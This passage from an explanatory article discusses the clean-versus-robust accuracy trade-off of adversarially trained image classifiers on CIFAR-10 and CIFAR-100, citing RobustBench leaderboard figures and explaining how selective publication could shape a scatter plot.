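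Combined classifiers mix the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one. An attacker can easily fool the ordinary network, so the robust one needs enough weight to determine the combined output on attacked images. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists one combination with 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, and another with 85.21% and 38.72%. The most robust single network has 75.22% and 42.66%. Mixing therefore adds eight to ten points of clean accuracy and loses one to four points of robust accuracy. Much of the accuracy lost by a single robust network is thus recoverable, but the best ordinary model in Bunzel's benchmark is still more accurate, at 96.08%.

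#### Results from 2026

The April 2026 leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, and Reznik and colleagues were still testing models that old in November 2026. The leaderboard's robustness figures change as attacks improve. The CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel ranks first, with 75.28% robust accuracy, falls to 73.10% under an attack that works around one of its added components. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, at 73.71%, is now first.

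Newer work outside the leaderboard reports the same kind of trade-off. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a small component to adversarially trained networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the component raises accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99 points but modestly lowers clean accuracy.

### What a hump in a scatter plot would mean

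A plot of published models could show clean accuracy rising and then falling even if robustness lowered it in every architecture. Suppose small networks have clean accuracies of 80%, 77% and 72% at robust accuracies of 0%, 30% and 60%, and large networks have 90%, 87% and 82% at the same levels. If researchers publish only the small networks at 0% and 60% and the large one at 30%, clean accuracy in the plot rises from 80% to 87% and then falls to 72%.

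Each architecture could also have a small accuracy peak that differences of ten points between architectures would hide. The valley in the CIFAR-10 table therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, just as a hump wouldn't have confirmed it.

RobustBench is also a poor place to look for a peak at low robustness. Its CIFAR-10 models are meant to withstand changes of 8/255 or close to it, and none has a robust accuracy between 7.4% and 29.3%. The five models below that range are defences that strong attacks defeated. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 has 20.5% accuracy under a weaker attack, which would put it in the empty range. Researchers have little reason to submit such a network to a leaderboard that ranks models by robustness, so a peak at small training perturbations could exist without appearing there.
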